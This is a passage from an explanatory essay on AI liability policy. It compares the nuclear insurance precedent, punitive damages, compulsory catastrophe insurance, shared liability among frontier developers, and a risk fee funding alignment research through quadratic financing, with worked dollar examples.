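Trout reports that people who have studied INPO found it very effective. Insurance deserves some of the credit, because a utility that left INPO would also have lost its membership in the mutual insurer. But compulsory insurance had existed for 22 years before Three Mile Island without producing anything like INPO. Trout also credits peer pressure, the threat of stricter regulation, and the utilities' knowledge that another accident would destroy public trust in all of them. The precedent shows that an insurer can strengthen an industry's efforts to police itself, but it is weak evidence that an insurance mandate would start such efforts.

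The law's clearest effect was on growth. According to Trout and colleagues, it gave insurers the confidence to enter the market and utilities the cover they needed to invest. It did less to reward care, because the government based the fees for its part of the cover on a plant's maximum power. An owner could lower them by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely. The scheme still brought the government a modest net profit.

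Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, partly because an accident could exceed any normal means of compensation. Weil thinks copying its liability rules would be a mistake. Regulators could require safe reactor designs while the public carried the risk of the largest losses, but nobody can yet write equivalent safety rules for AI systems of arbitrary capability. Weil wants developers to carry that risk so that they have a reason to reduce it.

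The figures support his concern about scale. The two private layers total about $13.5 billion, or 1.35% of a trillion-dollar loss. An AI version would need far larger layers to affect what developers do about disasters of that size. Its drafters would also have to define the event that triggers payment. A reactor accident is fairly easy to recognise, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind should have.

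### Making firms answer for their rivals

Friedman's proposal resembles the second layer of the nuclear scheme, but without its limit. If an AI firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, each contributing according to how risky it was. Friedman models the proposal on the funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer, and on federal deposit insurance, which charges banks partly by risk.

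If one of the five $100 billion firms causes the trillion-dollar disaster, it pays $100 billion and the other four pay everything they own, another $400 billion. Victims recover half their losses instead of a tenth. For a disaster costing $16 trillion, like Friedman's figure for Covid-19, they would recover about 3%, so the scheme adds a much smaller share of losses in the largest disasters.

The proposal has a greater effect on shared research. Each firm now expects to pay $500 million a year, with $100 million for its own disasters and $400 million for its rivals'. A firm that develops a better alignment method saves $50 million if it keeps the method secret and $250 million if it gives it to the other four. Friedman expects firms to agree to develop and share such tools, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) emphasises that firms would be free to find cheaper ways of reducing the shared risk.

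The scheme does not increase a firm's own reward for research that only it can use. Testing a particular model before release is still worth $50 million to its developer, which stood to lose its whole $100 billion with or without the scheme. But the testing is now also worth $200 million to the developer's rivals, who might pay for it or insist on it.

Firms may be less careful if their competitors pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the firm that caused the disaster spend everything it has before the others owe anything. He would allow exceptions, for instance if the firm were close to a major safety breakthrough and its collapse would send its staff to less careful developers. In that case, the other firms' contribution could be a loan.

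Fairness is a harder problem. In the example, a firm that had eliminated its own risk would still have a 1 in 250 chance each year of losing everything because a rival was reckless. Charging safer firms less should reduce this unfairness, but Friedman's suggested formula uses computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These mostly measure a firm's size, so the formula, like the government's nuclear fees, would give little credit for care. A firm that doubled its alignment research would owe the same share as before. Evaluations by independent experts would be a fairer basis if they were good enough.

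Shared liability also brings competitors together to discuss their products, and they could use meetings about safety tests to delay a rival's release or shut out newcomers. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive American antitrust law, but suggests writing an exemption into the statute to remove any doubt. A narrow exemption for sharing safety tools and test results would preserve most of the benefit to research, with less room for abuse. But developers would still all want victims' claims to fail, and they employ many of the experts who understand these systems.

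The table shows the most it would be worth spending each year to halve the disaster risk at one firm or at all five. It assumes that courts always find the responsible firm liable and that each proposal works as intended.

| Proposal | Who decides on the spending | To make one firm safer | To make all five safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages only | One firm | $50 million | $50 million |
| Weil's punitive damages | One firm | $500 million | $500 million |
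| Trout's mandate, with $200 billion of cover per firm | The shared insurer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Friedman's shared liability | One firm | $50 million | $250 million |
| Value to society | | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

Combining the proposals could work better, because a mutual that also covered Weil's punitive damages would value the shared research at the full $2.5 billion. But some states, including California and New York, do not let firms insure against punitive damages, so a legislature would have to change that rule too.

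### Taxes, grants and required safety work

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. A developer would pay the government a fee, based on the expected damage, before training a model above a set level of computing power. Trout describes this as a form of government insurance that can also be seen as a tax on risk.

The government would base the fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would pay more for answers that were more common than the respondents predicted. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee.

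Some of the revenue would go to research through *quadratic financing*, a method of matching private contributions. In its standard form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each gave $1.12 million to the $28 million programme, the government would add the other $22.4 million, but it would add nothing if a single developer gave the same $5.6 million total. Public money would go mainly to research that many firms find useful, though firms could exploit the formula by secretly agreeing to support each other's projects.

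Weil generally likes taxes on harmful activities but doubts that one would work for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A tax on size would therefore discourage AI in general instead of misalignment. Weil adds that if regulators could measure the danger before release, they could decide whether to allow the model instead of taxing it. Trout's survey is meant to get around this difficulty, but its accuracy for disasters that have never happened is unknown, and the juries in Weil's proposal would need much the same estimate.

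Grants and prizes don't require anyone to price a catastrophe, but they give a developer no reason to use the results. A tax makes firms pay every year and can also fund research, if someone can set it at a sensible level. Required safety work before release takes effect soonest and doesn't depend on a firm's wealth, but Weil points out that regulators can demand established precautions much more easily than new discoveries. A government could still require developers to spend a minimum amount on research, though some of the money would go to work they would have done anyway.

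Only some of these measures would fund research. Public grants and Trout's fee would, and so would the shared insurer if it acted as Trout expects. Punitive damages and shared liability reward a developer for being less dangerous, which it can achieve without research, by moving more slowly or not releasing a model. That caution may even do more than research to prevent a disaster in the next few years, but delaying a model does not show competitors how to make theirs safe.

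The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not include punitive damages for near misses, compulsory catastrophe insurance or shared liability. Illinois's yearly outside audits, due to begin in 2028, come closest to Ramakrishnan's call for independent investigators, and they will apply whether or not anyone sues.
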